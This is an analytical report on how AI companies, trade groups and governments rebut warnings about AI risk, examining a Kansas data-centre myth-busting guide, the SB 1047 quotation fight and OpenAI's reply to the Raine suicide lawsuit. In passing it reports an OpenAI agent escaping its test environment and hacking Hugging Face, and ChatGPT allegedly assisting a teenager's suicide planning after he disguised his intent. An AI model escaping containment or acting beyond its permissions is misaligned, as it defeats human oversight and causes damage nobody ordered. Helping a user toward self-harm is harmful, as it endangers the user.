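# How companies and governments rebut claims about AI risk

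## What is being rebutted, and who answers

Public warnings about artificial intelligence now draw organised replies from companies that build AI systems, their investors and trade groups, and governments that want the industry to grow. These replies appear on websites, in letters to legislators, in press statements and in paid advertising.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit his job at the AI company Anthropic and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligent AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *Bill Gates' big AI warning*. In the middle of that month, President Donald Trump responded to such warnings in a phone call to a technology conference in Los Angeles. "The robots will not be taking over," he said, and "the whole thing is a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Coxon's complaint was about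 the odds and who gets to take the risk, but Trump responded to a prediction and gave the audience no way to judge the odds.

In this report, a *rebuttal* is a public answer that calls a claim false, exaggerated, out of context or made in bad faith, whether or not the answer is right. Trump's reply called AI risks a "hoax", which implies that the claims are both false and made in bad faith, and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). A *rebuttal page* is a standing document that lists claims and answers them one by one, often under the labels "myth" and "fact". A *rebuttal campaign* is a coordinated series of rebuttals by one body or several allied ones. All of these are part of *public affairs*, the work an organisation does to influence lawmakers, officials and public opinion on policy, which also includes lobbying,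 testimony and commissioned research that rebut no one in particular.

### The claims

The warnings cover four broad subjects. People who live near the data centres that run AI complain of local harm, such as heavy water use or exhaust from gas turbines. Parents and doctors warn of harm to users. The gravest cases involve teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. Economists, unions and some AI executives forecast job loss. Some researchers, executives and campaigners warn of catastrophe, up to human extinction.

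Warnings of an AI catastrophe include at least two very different claims. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told NBC that AI is "powerful enough to drive events" that cause a billion deaths, referring to people with ill intent using the latest tools. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, worries about the systems themselves. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, TVW, he argued that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. The rebuttal "The robots will not be taking over" responds to Scher's claim, whether or not it is convincing, but not to Gates's, because people could use AI to cause mass deaths even if the AI had no goals of its own.

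Claims also differ in the evidence behind them. *Observed evidence* consists of measurements or records of something that has happened. In the summer of 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators later found that nearly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part, IBTimes UK reported, citing Reuters. The argument about this incident is over what it means.

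*Modelled evidence* is a result calculated from assumptions and inputs, such as an estimate of how much pollution a turbine adds to the air downwind. People who rebut warnings about AI use models too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants Congress to pass a national AI law that would override state laws. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that such a law would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast noted in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI. So more than nine-tenths of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

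A *judgement-based estimate* is a probability that an informed person states without a model that others can rerun. Scher cited one from a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. He said the "sort of median view" was "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if its makers keep building it, though he was paraphrasing the survey question. Another team could repeat the survey, but it would only be collecting opinions again, with no calculation to check.

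The subject of a claim about AI risk doesn't fully determine the kind of evidence behind it. The argument over jobs draws on payroll figures as well as forecasts. The argument about extinction necessarily rests on judgement, but the Hugging Face attack is observed evidence for one step in it, that an AI system can escape its enclosure and do damage nobody ordered. How much evidence for one step should change anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction is harder to say, and depends on the difference between weak and strong evidence.

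### Who answers

Developers have the most direct stake, because claims about AI risk can affect their revenue, investors' confidence, and their exposure to lawsuits and new rules. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyses 75 documents by theme, drawn from the leading results of searches of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic websites for seven words such as "harm" and "accountability". The companies assigned responsibility to themselves, users, governments and civil society, but left it vague who would face consequences when a product hurt somebody. Anthropic asked for regulation that was "as surgical as possible". Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, which decides who pays for a harm and could require Google to pay. The paper is interpretive and openly critical, and a more sympathetic reader might code some of the same sentences as ordinary prudence.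 But readers can check the quotations, which suggest why a developer can fight a particular bill while truthfully saying that it favours regulation.

Developers also issue warnings. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI firms to "pace" the development of their models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. TVW reported that some sceptics think such warnings help the companies, because talk of doomsday distracts from present harms and could produce rules that favour the giants over smaller competitors. When a firm or industry bends regulation to its own benefit, it is called *regulatory capture*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He warns instead about centralised control of AI, because he expects AI to stand between people and their information.

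Trade groups speak for many companies, so a member can let the group make an unpopular argument without attaching its own name. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Investors tend to work less visibly. In May 2026 the Trump administration drafted an order that would have let the government examine powerful new models for up to 90 days before developers shared them with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington advisory firm; the order that Trump signed in June allows 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* relayed an account by the consultant Craig McDonogh that Trump had postponed the stricter version after pushback from industry, including from David Sacks. Sacks is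 a venture capitalist and a former White House adviser on AI, so he is hard to classify as either an investor or an official. The consultancy EY also attributed the delay to concerns about innovation, both in industry and inside the White House. Whoever had the most influence, money was at stake, because a wait before release delays sales.

State economic development agencies recruit employers, often with tax breaks, and count the promised investment as their own achievement. When residents object to a data centre, the agency is defending a deal it helped to make. Elected officials share that interest, but they also need the objectors' votes. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

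The White House publicly backs the AI industry's growth. Trump has said that AI could make up as much as 25% of the country's economic output. In its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House wrote that government should partner with innovators, "not stifle them". The White House answers state legislators as well as critics of the technology. In February 2026 its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

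Regulators have authority and budgets to protect, and they take criticism from both directions. One example is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act against the makers of the largest models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published in Lawfare, cited a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office therefore has reason to emphasize its powers to the public while assuring companies that it means to use them gently.

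Several of these bodies both promote the industry and oversee it. The brief of the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, covers both "innovation and adoption" and model testing. The US federal government's model-testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. According to BGR, the May draft of Trump's order did not list Commerce among the bodies to consult, but the signed version did. California's governor announced the state's main AI safety law under the headline *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), and included a passage on the state's "AI dominance". A body with both roles would find it easier to promote the industry if people believed its reassurances, though this does not show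 that any particular statement is false.

People who warn about AI risk have interests of their own. A nonprofit that exists to prevent an AI disaster raises money from donors who think one is likely. A legislator with a safety bill wants the danger to look urgent. A developer that warns about a rival's recklessness is also criticizing a competitor.

### The rules in force

In late 2026 the European Union and California bind AI developers by law, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The European Commission (2026) says in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began on 2 August 2026. Makers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most advanced models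 must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. The AI Office can request information, seek access to a model for testing, require safety measures, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and ask it to withdraw a model, although the Commission describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish a safety framework. The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general enforce civil penalties. The federal arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation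 and Security* (2026). Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency judges to have sufficiently advanced hacking abilities, and under section 3(c) it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

The difference between binding and voluntary safeguards matters because "safeguards already exist" is a natural reply to a warning. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check companies' conduct against it. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump that promises internal controls,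 an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. By 2 December Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. None of these arrangements limits layoffs or exhaust from data centres.

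### Testing both sides

Official answers are sometimes right. Suppose a critic had called the June order a licensing scheme for AI. The White House's fact sheet denies that the order authorises one, and section 3(c) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, supports the denial. The denial is accurate even though the White House has a large interest in the matter. Warnings can also be wrong, by misreporting a document or exaggerating a number, so the following chapters ask the same questions about both warnings and answers.

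1. Is the claim quoted fairly? Both sides can slip here, and so can reporters. Gates spoke of "a billion deaths". The Hindustan Times, in its opening sentence, had him saying "billions", in quotation marks.
2. Does the answer address that claim, or a neighbouring one that is easier to knock down? Trump's reply to the September warnings is the example already given.
3. Could the evidence have shown the harm, if the harm were there? An air monitor upwind of a turbine will report clean air whatever the turbine emits. The same question catches a warning for which any outcome at all would count as confirmation.
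4. Who pays for the message? Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, speaks for member companies that would rather follow one national rulebook than many state ones.

Payment is the easiest of these to look up and to overuse. CCIA's members stand to gain if legislators believe the $600 billion figure. That is a good reason to check Wagener's assumptions about adoption line by line, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

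## How a myth-and-fact page is built

A rebuttal page is easier to check line by line than a speech or a letter, because each claim appears beside its answer. One of the most detailed is the *Data Center Myth-Busting Reference Guide*, which the Kansas Department of Commerce published in June 2026 to help answer people who object to data-centre projects. The department recruits employers and helps to vet these projects before they receive state incentives. The guide covers ten claims, marking each claim with a red MYTH label and each reply with a green FACT label. Some entries add an amber CAUTION label where the claim is partly true, and every entry ends with a BOTTOM LINE, a plain-language summary "for direct communication".

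Both supporters and critics of the AI industry use this layout. The Lone Star Infrastructure Alliance's *Don't Let Misinformation Stall Texas*, a campaign page in favour of data centres, contrasts its own "facts" with its opponents' "fear". The Maryland Tech Council has a two-column table on power bills and water, and the American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* applies the format to a proposed freeze on state AI laws. Among the critics, Kneese and Woluchem (2025) set "The myth says" against "The evidence shows" in *Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity*, written for the research institute Data & Society. The American Public Power Association uses the format to answer people who doubt the industry's growth. Its "myth" is that AI's rising electricity use is "all hype", and its reply is that US data centres used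 nearly three times as much power in 2025 as in 2018.

The writer of a myth-and-fact page has to choose a claim, word it, select facts and a total to compare them with, cite sources and write a summary. Any of these steps can make the page misleading, even if every sentence is true.

### Choosing the claim

A fair page addresses the objections that people press hardest and that have the best evidence. The Kansas page mostly does this, with entries on water, power bills, noise, strain on the grid and whether the tax revenue justifies the tax breaks.

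Other entries are easier to rebut. Myth 7 is that data centres will turn the water supply into "black sludge". The department finds no documented basis for that and names nobody who has said it. Myth 6 is that every enquiry from a developer will end in a building, which isn't a warning. The list of ten looks complete, so few readers will notice that no entry deals with air pollution. Backup generators appear only as a source of noise, although exhaust is the main complaint about xAI's data centre in Memphis.

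Kansas says that it often states its myths "verbatim", but it gives no speaker, date or place for any of them, so nobody can check the wording. The White House's "Media Offenders" page is easier to check. It gives the outlet, the reporter and usually the headline, then a category such as "Bias" or "Lie", followed by "The Offense", "The Truth", "Key Points" and "Sources". One entry attacks a Wall Street Journal headline that Italian pasta was "poised to disappear" from American shops. The White House calls this "an exaggerated lie" because the tariffs would affect only 16% of Italian pasta imports. Anyone can find the article and judge whether the reply is fair. The page's *Omission of context* list from June 2026 and the first page of its *Bias* list from April 2026 contain no entry about AI.

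### Wording it

Myth 1 in the Kansas guide is "A data center will drain all the water in our community." The department expands this to include rivers running dry and residents having nothing to drink. To refute it, the department only has to show that some water would be left. A resident with a smaller worry, such as the town having to drill a new well or restrict lawn watering in August, gets no direct answer. The department could have written "A data center can use as much water as several thousand residents", which readers could check against the guide's own figures.

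In the noise entry, the label doesn't match the text. The red label marks as a myth the claim that data centres are "deafening" and will destroy residents' quality of life. Under the green label, the department's heading begins "Noise is a real concern, not a manufactured one". The department then reports that backup generators can reach 85 to 100 decibels and that most local noise rules predate constant, low-frequency industrial noise. Someone who reads only the red labels will conclude that the neighbours are wrong about noise, even though the full entry partly supports them.

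Vague wording protects the writer in a different way. The federal government's nearest equivalent to the Kansas guide is *The Truth About AI Data Centers* (Walsh, 2026), an opinion article by Tim Walsh, an assistant secretary at the US Energy Department. Walsh lists among "the most common misconceptions" that data centers use "enormous amounts of water", but he doesn't say how much would be enormous or how much they use. He responds that "many modern facilities" recirculate their cooling water, which is true but leaves open how many do not.

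In *The Data Center Water Use Hoax*, a March paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Mahmood (2026) applies one label to two claims, that AI data centres use a lot of water and that they will raise household water costs. A data centre that uses a tiny share of the nation's water could still raise a town's bills if the town had to build a new treatment plant to serve it. "Hoax" also implies that somebody set out to deceive, but Mahmood's verdict on the journalists and senators he criticises is "politicized incompetence".

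Writers who start from a question can address a concern about a burden or a risk without telling readers they have fallen for a myth. The European Commission does this on its service-desk site, which explains the AI Act in ordinary questions and answers.

### Choosing the facts

For Myth 1, Kansas describes three ways to cool a data centre. Air cooling uses no water on site, closed-loop cooling circulates the same water through sealed pipes, and evaporative towers, which lose water to the air, use the most. This explanation is useful because the differences between cooling methods are the main reason no single number describes a data centre's water use.

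The examples that follow all support the same side. Google's air-cooled site in Pflugerville, Texas, used about 10,000 gallons of water in all of 2024. The Google site that used the most, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day that year, as Molly Taft reported in a WIRED article that Undark (2025) republished. At that rate, the Iowa site uses Pflugerville's annual total in under six minutes. Most of Google's sites used substantially less than Iowa, so neither is typical, but a resident weighing a proposal needs to see both ends of the range.

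A myth-and-fact page can also present promises as facts. The guide lists Equinix's commitment to avoid evaporative cooling where water is scarce, and Google's to replenish more water than it consumes by 2030. The Lone Star Infrastructure Alliance puts "water-positive commitments by 2030" in a column headed "What the Data Shows". A commitment for 2030 isn't data about 2026, and a town can rely on it only if the developer writes it into a contract. In its CAUTION box, Kansas advises communities to negotiate limits on water use and not to assume that developers will follow best practice. The Texas page has no such box and makes no concession on any of its six myths.

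### Choosing the denominator

A denominator is the total that a writer compares a quantity with. Kansas gives a figure of about 530,000 gallons of water a day for a 100-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling, or about 193 million gallons a year.

Mahmood puts national freshwater consumption at about 132 billion gallons a day. The Kansas site would account for 0.0004% of that, or one gallon in every 249,000. Household use is a better yardstick for a town. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, equates 17.4 billion gallons a year with the household use of 580,000 Americans, or about 82 gallons per person per day. At that rate, the site would use as much water as about 6,450 people do at home. Per-person comparisons also depend on which uses are included. Willison (2025) quotes an estimate by the blogger Andy Masley that the average American's "lifestyle" consumes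 422 gallons of fresh water a day, far more than household use alone.

| 530,000 gallons a day, set against | Size of that total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US freshwater consumption (Mahmood) | 132 billion gallons a day | 0.0004% |
| Home use in a town of 20,000 (EPRI's rate) | 1.64 million gallons a day | 32% |
| Home use of one person (EPRI's rate) | 82 gallons a day | about 6,450 people |
| "Lifestyle" consumption of one person (Willison, quoting Masley) | 422 gallons a day | about 1,260 people |

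All four results are correct. The national percentage is a good reply to someone who thinks data centres are using up the country's fresh water, but it doesn't help a town council decide whether its waterworks can supply a customer that needs about a third as much water as all the town's households combined.

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) notes that data centres have no "national reservoir" to draw on and rely mostly on treated water from local public systems. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), material for Vermont's legislature, counts about 50,000 community water systems in the United States, more than nine in ten of them small or medium-sized. Annual averages hide the peak demand these systems must meet on the hottest day of the year. According to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a large, state-of-the-art site with evaporative cooling often needs more than a million gallons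 on a peak summer day, and some planned sites may need eight million.

Mahmood's national arithmetic holds up. He estimates that all US data centres use 200 to 580 million gallons a day, and calculates that even the top figure is under 0.5% of national consumption. That figure seems to cover only the water that power stations use to supply data centres, which the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) puts at 211 billion gallons for 2023, citing a federal report. Adding the 17.4 billion gallons that EPRI gives for the sites themselves raises the total to about 626 million gallons a day, which is still 0.47%. Others think the estimate is too high. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) argues that it ignores the wind and solar power that technology companies buy. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a Berkeley Lab paper on the subject, told Taft that he increasingly doubts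 whether power-station water should be counted, since other industries rarely include it. The inputs are uncertain too. The Pacific Institute (2026) found that counts of US data centres range from about 1,500 to nearly 5,000.

Mahmood's local argument is weaker. He expects data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, to use 900 million gallons of water in 2025 and golf courses 29 billion, and he quotes a line giving the data centres' share as 0.12% of "the country's" water use. That should read "the county's", because 900 million is 0.12% of 750 billion gallons, and the country consumes about 48 trillion a year. The golf comparison is also popular with the industry, whose new AI Infrastructure Coalition used it in a Fox News article in November 2025. It shows that golf uses more water, but not whether a dry county has enough for both. Mahmood still recommends that states exempt qualifying data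 centres from "local discretionary denial" and that Congress limit states' power to block projects under the Clean Water Act. A national percentage doesn't justify this, because the officials who would lose power know how much water the town has.

Critics have made bigger mistakes with denominators. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population. After Masley questioned the figure, Hao and a Chilean collaborator traced the error to a government document that labelled residents' water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. Dividing the printed total by the 88,000 residents would have exposed the error, since it gives each about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass. Hao (2025) published a correction, took full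 responsibility and thanked Masley. The corrected figure is 1.045 times the population's use. She also changed a sentence that said AI could "consume" more than a trillion gallons a year, because the estimate was for water withdrawn, some of which is returned.

Hao and Masley still disagree about Cerrillos. Hao's ratio of 104% uses the 169 litres a second that Google could have drawn at most, because she sees no agreed way to discount a proposed site's maximum. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the site at about 22% of the city's use, and at only 3% of the municipal system that supplies it. The percentages differ depending on whether one counts permitted or expected use and where one draws the edge of the system. Google dropped the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effect of climate change on the aquifer, which none of the three percentages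 measures.

The best-known water statistic measures use per chatbot query. EESI repeats the estimate that a 100-word prompt uses about a bottle of water. Submer (2026), a company that sells cooling equipment, rejects the "bottle per query" figure and says that even the figure's original author doesn't support it. Submer also criticizes the figure that defenders of AI prefer, about five drops, because it leaves out the water used to generate the electricity. According to Submer, credible estimates differ more than a thousandfold. Submer has products to sell to people who worry about water, but this is the most even-handed treatment of a number on any of these pages.

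### Citing the sources

A useful citation lets readers find the original number and see what it measured. The Lone Star Infrastructure Alliance cites nothing for its claim that data centres use 1% of Texas's water, so readers can't tell which year the figure covers or whether it includes power stations. The White House does cite sources, but all three sources for one entry, a complaint that reporters ignored the astronauts of Artemis II, are social media posts by its own staff.

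The Kansas guide cites much more, naming sources under most of its entries and listing 35 at the end. Several are companies with something to sell. Microsoft and Equinix run data centres, Schneider Electric sells power equipment, Ecologix sells water-treatment systems, and Larson Davis sells noise monitors. Not all of these firms gain from denying a problem. The guide's remark about outdated noise rules came from Larson Davis. Schneider Electric supplied its most alarming story about the grid, in which 60 data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected at once in July 2024 and left a surplus of 1,500 megawatts that operators had to rebalance quickly. A vendor does best when the problem is real and its product fixes it, which may help explain why the guide so often concludes that engineering can solve the problem.

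Many of the department's "primary sources" are second-hand. One is itself a page called "Myths vs. Reality", from an association of water-plant operators in Florida. The guide's figure of 7.4 extra jobs for every data-centre job comes from the Wyandotte Economic Development Council in Kansas City, Kansas, which was citing the property firm CBRE. Mahmood cites a McKinsey figure of 3.5. The department also lists a report by the watchdog Good Jobs First, which Kneese and Woluchem cite for the finding that at least ten states lose more than $100 million to data-centre subsidies, but the guide's entry on tax revenue includes nothing from that report.

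The 530,000-gallon figure changed meaning as it passed from one writer to the next. Kansas credits it to EESI and, by way of a trade publication, to the International Energy Agency (IEA). EESI's article doesn't contain the figure. It says that large sites can use up to 5 million gallons a day, which Kansas leaves out. In Network World's *Why do data centers need so much water?* (2026), the 530,000 gallons describes a "typical" 100-megawatt site, whatever its cooling, but Kansas applies it only to evaporative cooling. Network World adds that this equals the use of 6,500 homes, or about 82 gallons a day per home. That is EPRI's figure for one person, so somebody probably mistook people for homes. At EESI's rate for households, the correct number is about 1,760 homes.

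Kansas's figure of 530,000 gallons a day for the most water-intensive kind of cooling is also hard to reconcile with the industry average in its guide, 1.9 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site running at full capacity, which uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, would need about 1.2 million gallons a day, more than double Kansas's figure. A site running well below capacity would use less. The 530,000 gallons could also be too high. Daily Maverick reported that the IEA's worldwide totals include water used by power stations, and if Kansas's figure does too, the site itself draws less than the guide says.

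Mahmood's most sweeping claim is that there is "not a single instance" of AI infrastructure raising water prices anywhere in America. He supports it by quoting "one expert", Masley. The Carnegie Endowment calls Masley "the most influential debunker of data center myths" on its podcast page for *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), and Hao's correction shows that his checking can be very good. But Masley told Taft that he is not an expert, "just some guy". Because he has looked hard, his failure to find a case is some evidence for the claim, but it doesn't prove that no case exists. A utility's rate filings would be better evidence for any particular town.

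### Writing the summary line

People who are short of time read the BOTTOM LINE and little else, so it needs to include any caveat that changes the answer. Kansas's entry on electricity bills does this. State law stops utilities from giving data centres the usual discount for new industry, and large users must pay for the transmission upgrades they need. The department's CAUTION box adds that utilities can still ask regulators for permission to recover the cost of new lines and substations from all customers, and that a typical household in Virginia faced an increase of about $8.51 a month. The BOTTOM LINE says that the law shields residents from direct subsidies and that they are right to watch rate cases.

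On other subjects, the summary leaves out part of the entry. In the text of Myth 7, the department writes that "there is no evidence" that data centres discharge untreated industrial waste into drinking water, but in the summary it states flatly that they "do not". On land, the summary is more candid than the entry's facts. The department describes buffer zones as "standard engineering practice" in the facts, but warns in the summary that "they do not happen automatically".

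The most serious mismatch is in the tax entry. Kansas reports that a data centre that invests $1 billion owes an estimated $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year, at the average national rate. According to the CAUTION box, Kansas exempts data centres from sales tax for 20 years if they invest at least $250 million and create at least 20 jobs. The exemption is meant to attract projects like the $1 billion one. Yet the summary says that a site with "full sales and personal property taxation" can bring in tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it doesn't mention the exemption.

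The department's summary on water says that the fear of a drained community "assumes 1970s technology", but the department's own text dates Microsoft's switch to cooling without evaporation to new designs from August 2024. Network World, which Kansas cites, quotes a cooling-system supplier as saying that some of the largest operators still use open cooling towers "even today". Kansas also writes that good engineering can cut on-site use "to near zero". That is true of air cooling, but air cooling needs more electricity, and the power station may need water to generate it. The guide says closed-loop systems can save up to 70%, which would still leave the 100-megawatt site using about 160,000 gallons a day. An accurate summary of the entry would say that a new data centre may use almost no water or as much as several thousand people use at home, and that residents should settle which before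 they sign.

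## Selective quotation and disputed readings of a text

Several summary lines in the Kansas guide left out a caveat that the full entry contained. Quotations can also omit caveats, and readers are less likely to notice because quotation marks suggest that the writer has changed nothing. *Selective quotation* means quoting accurately but leaving out context that would change how readers understand the words. In 2025, OpenAI made this complaint in its response to a lawsuit from the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide, and the full text was under seal. A year earlier, a California senator and two investment firms had accused each other of misreading a public bill.

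### How a true quotation misleads

Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before release and keep the ability to shut them down in an emergency. Two of its most vocal opponents were Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. On 1 July, Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) answered both firms in four numbered points. Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Each side quoted the other, so a reader can compare the two letters to see how leaving words out affects a quotation's meaning.

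Cutting a condition from a quotation can turn a narrow claim into a broad one. Wiener wrote that the San Francisco area's lead in technology was "not going to change due to a requirement" that the largest labs do safety testing they had already promised. In its reply, a16z ended the sentence at "change". Wiener had denied that one bill would drive the industry out of California, but in the shortened version he seems to predict that nothing will. The firm rebutted that broader prediction by noting that California ranked ninth among the states for new tech businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023. Those figures predate the bill, so they can't show what it would do. They could support the argument that California already drives companies away and should not add another burden, which a16z could have made without shortening the quotation.

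Leaving out the surrounding text has a similar effect. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to generate outputs. a16z quoted part of this definition and warned that the bill might "sweep in a wide array of ordinary tools". Y Combinator had made a similar claim about Google's search algorithm. But the bill's safety duties applied to "covered models". A model trained from scratch was covered only if its training took at least 10^26 computing operations and cost at least $100 million, so a spam filter could meet the definition of AI and still fall far below those thresholds.

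An accurate quotation can also become outdated when the text is amended. In the summer of 2024, SB 1047 would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Some opponents told the public that developers would have to prove or guarantee safety, although the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In a letter, a16z quoted that line accurately and raised a better objection, that the bill explained only what the phrase did not mean. In August, legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Anyone who used a16z's letter against the bill that reached the governor in September would have been quoting a deleted provision.

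Hedges are the easiest part of a quotation to lose, because a writer only has to change a verb. In the body of his letter, Wiener quoted Y Combinator's statement that developers "could" go to jail and a claim that the bill "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development", but his opening summary of the firms' statements said the bill "will send" developers to prison and "will effectively ban" open-source releases. He may have had blunter remarks from podcasts or social media in mind, but he didn't cite any. a16z similarly turned a possible delay by Apple into a refusal. It wrote that Apple and Meta had announced they "will not be making AI models available" in the European Union because of its regulations, but for Apple it cited a news article headlined "Apple may delay AI features in the EU because of its big tech law". That law was the EU's Digital Markets Act, which deals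 with competition, while a16z was using the example to warn about a bill that resembled the EU's AI Act.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He later confided suicidal thoughts to it and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's press release *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" their son in planning his death. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, citing its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users.

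The family's case drew on Adam's chats with ChatGPT and on counts of what they contained. According to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content, and the family alleges that the company never ended the conversation.

OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025, in court and on its website. Its web statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), describes the chats in the complaint as "selective portions" that "require more context". In the court filing, its lawyers argued that the full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause the death. They wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal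 (2025). They added that he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that he felt his cries for help to people around him had gone unanswered.

Any lawyer who writes a complaint from seven months of chats has to select, so readers learn little from the word "selective." The important question is whether the missing chats would change the meaning of the ones the family used. More than 100 referrals to help would do so if the family had claimed that ChatGPT never offered any, but Arshad's account of the lawsuit already included ChatGPT sometimes offering crisis resources and often not. Both sides could be telling the truth, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous advice in another.

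The counts don't resolve the dispute either. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals has no denominator. If each referral had been a reply to a different one of the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems flagged, about 27% of those messages would have drawn a referral. Nobody outside the case knows whether the referrals were spread that way, whether they came early or late, or whether ChatGPT carried on with the subject straight afterwards. The family's figure of 1,275 times that ChatGPT "mentioned suicide" mixes good replies with bad ones. It would include, for example, each time ChatGPT gave the full name of the main American helpline, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

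OpenAI's most relevant context is its claim, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, that Adam got around ChatGPT's safeguards by repeatedly disguising his intentions. If he did, some of ChatGPT's replies would look less reckless than they do when quoted alone. Even so, OpenAI's own detection software flagged 377 messages, which suggests that the disguise often didn't work on that software. Readers would need to see which replies followed which messages.

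News reports also cut OpenAI's words in a way that hurt the company. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* quoted the filing as attributing the harm to Adam's misuse and improper use, but left out the condition that opens the passage, "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event". Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* included it. OpenAI's main position was that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Misuse was a fallback in case the court found otherwise, which is a routine way for defendants to plead. Even with that condition, OpenAI was asking a court to consider putting some of the blame on a dead 16-year-old, partly because he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected to this, calling the filing "disturbing" and saying that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, for using ChatGPT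 "in the very way it was programmed to act".

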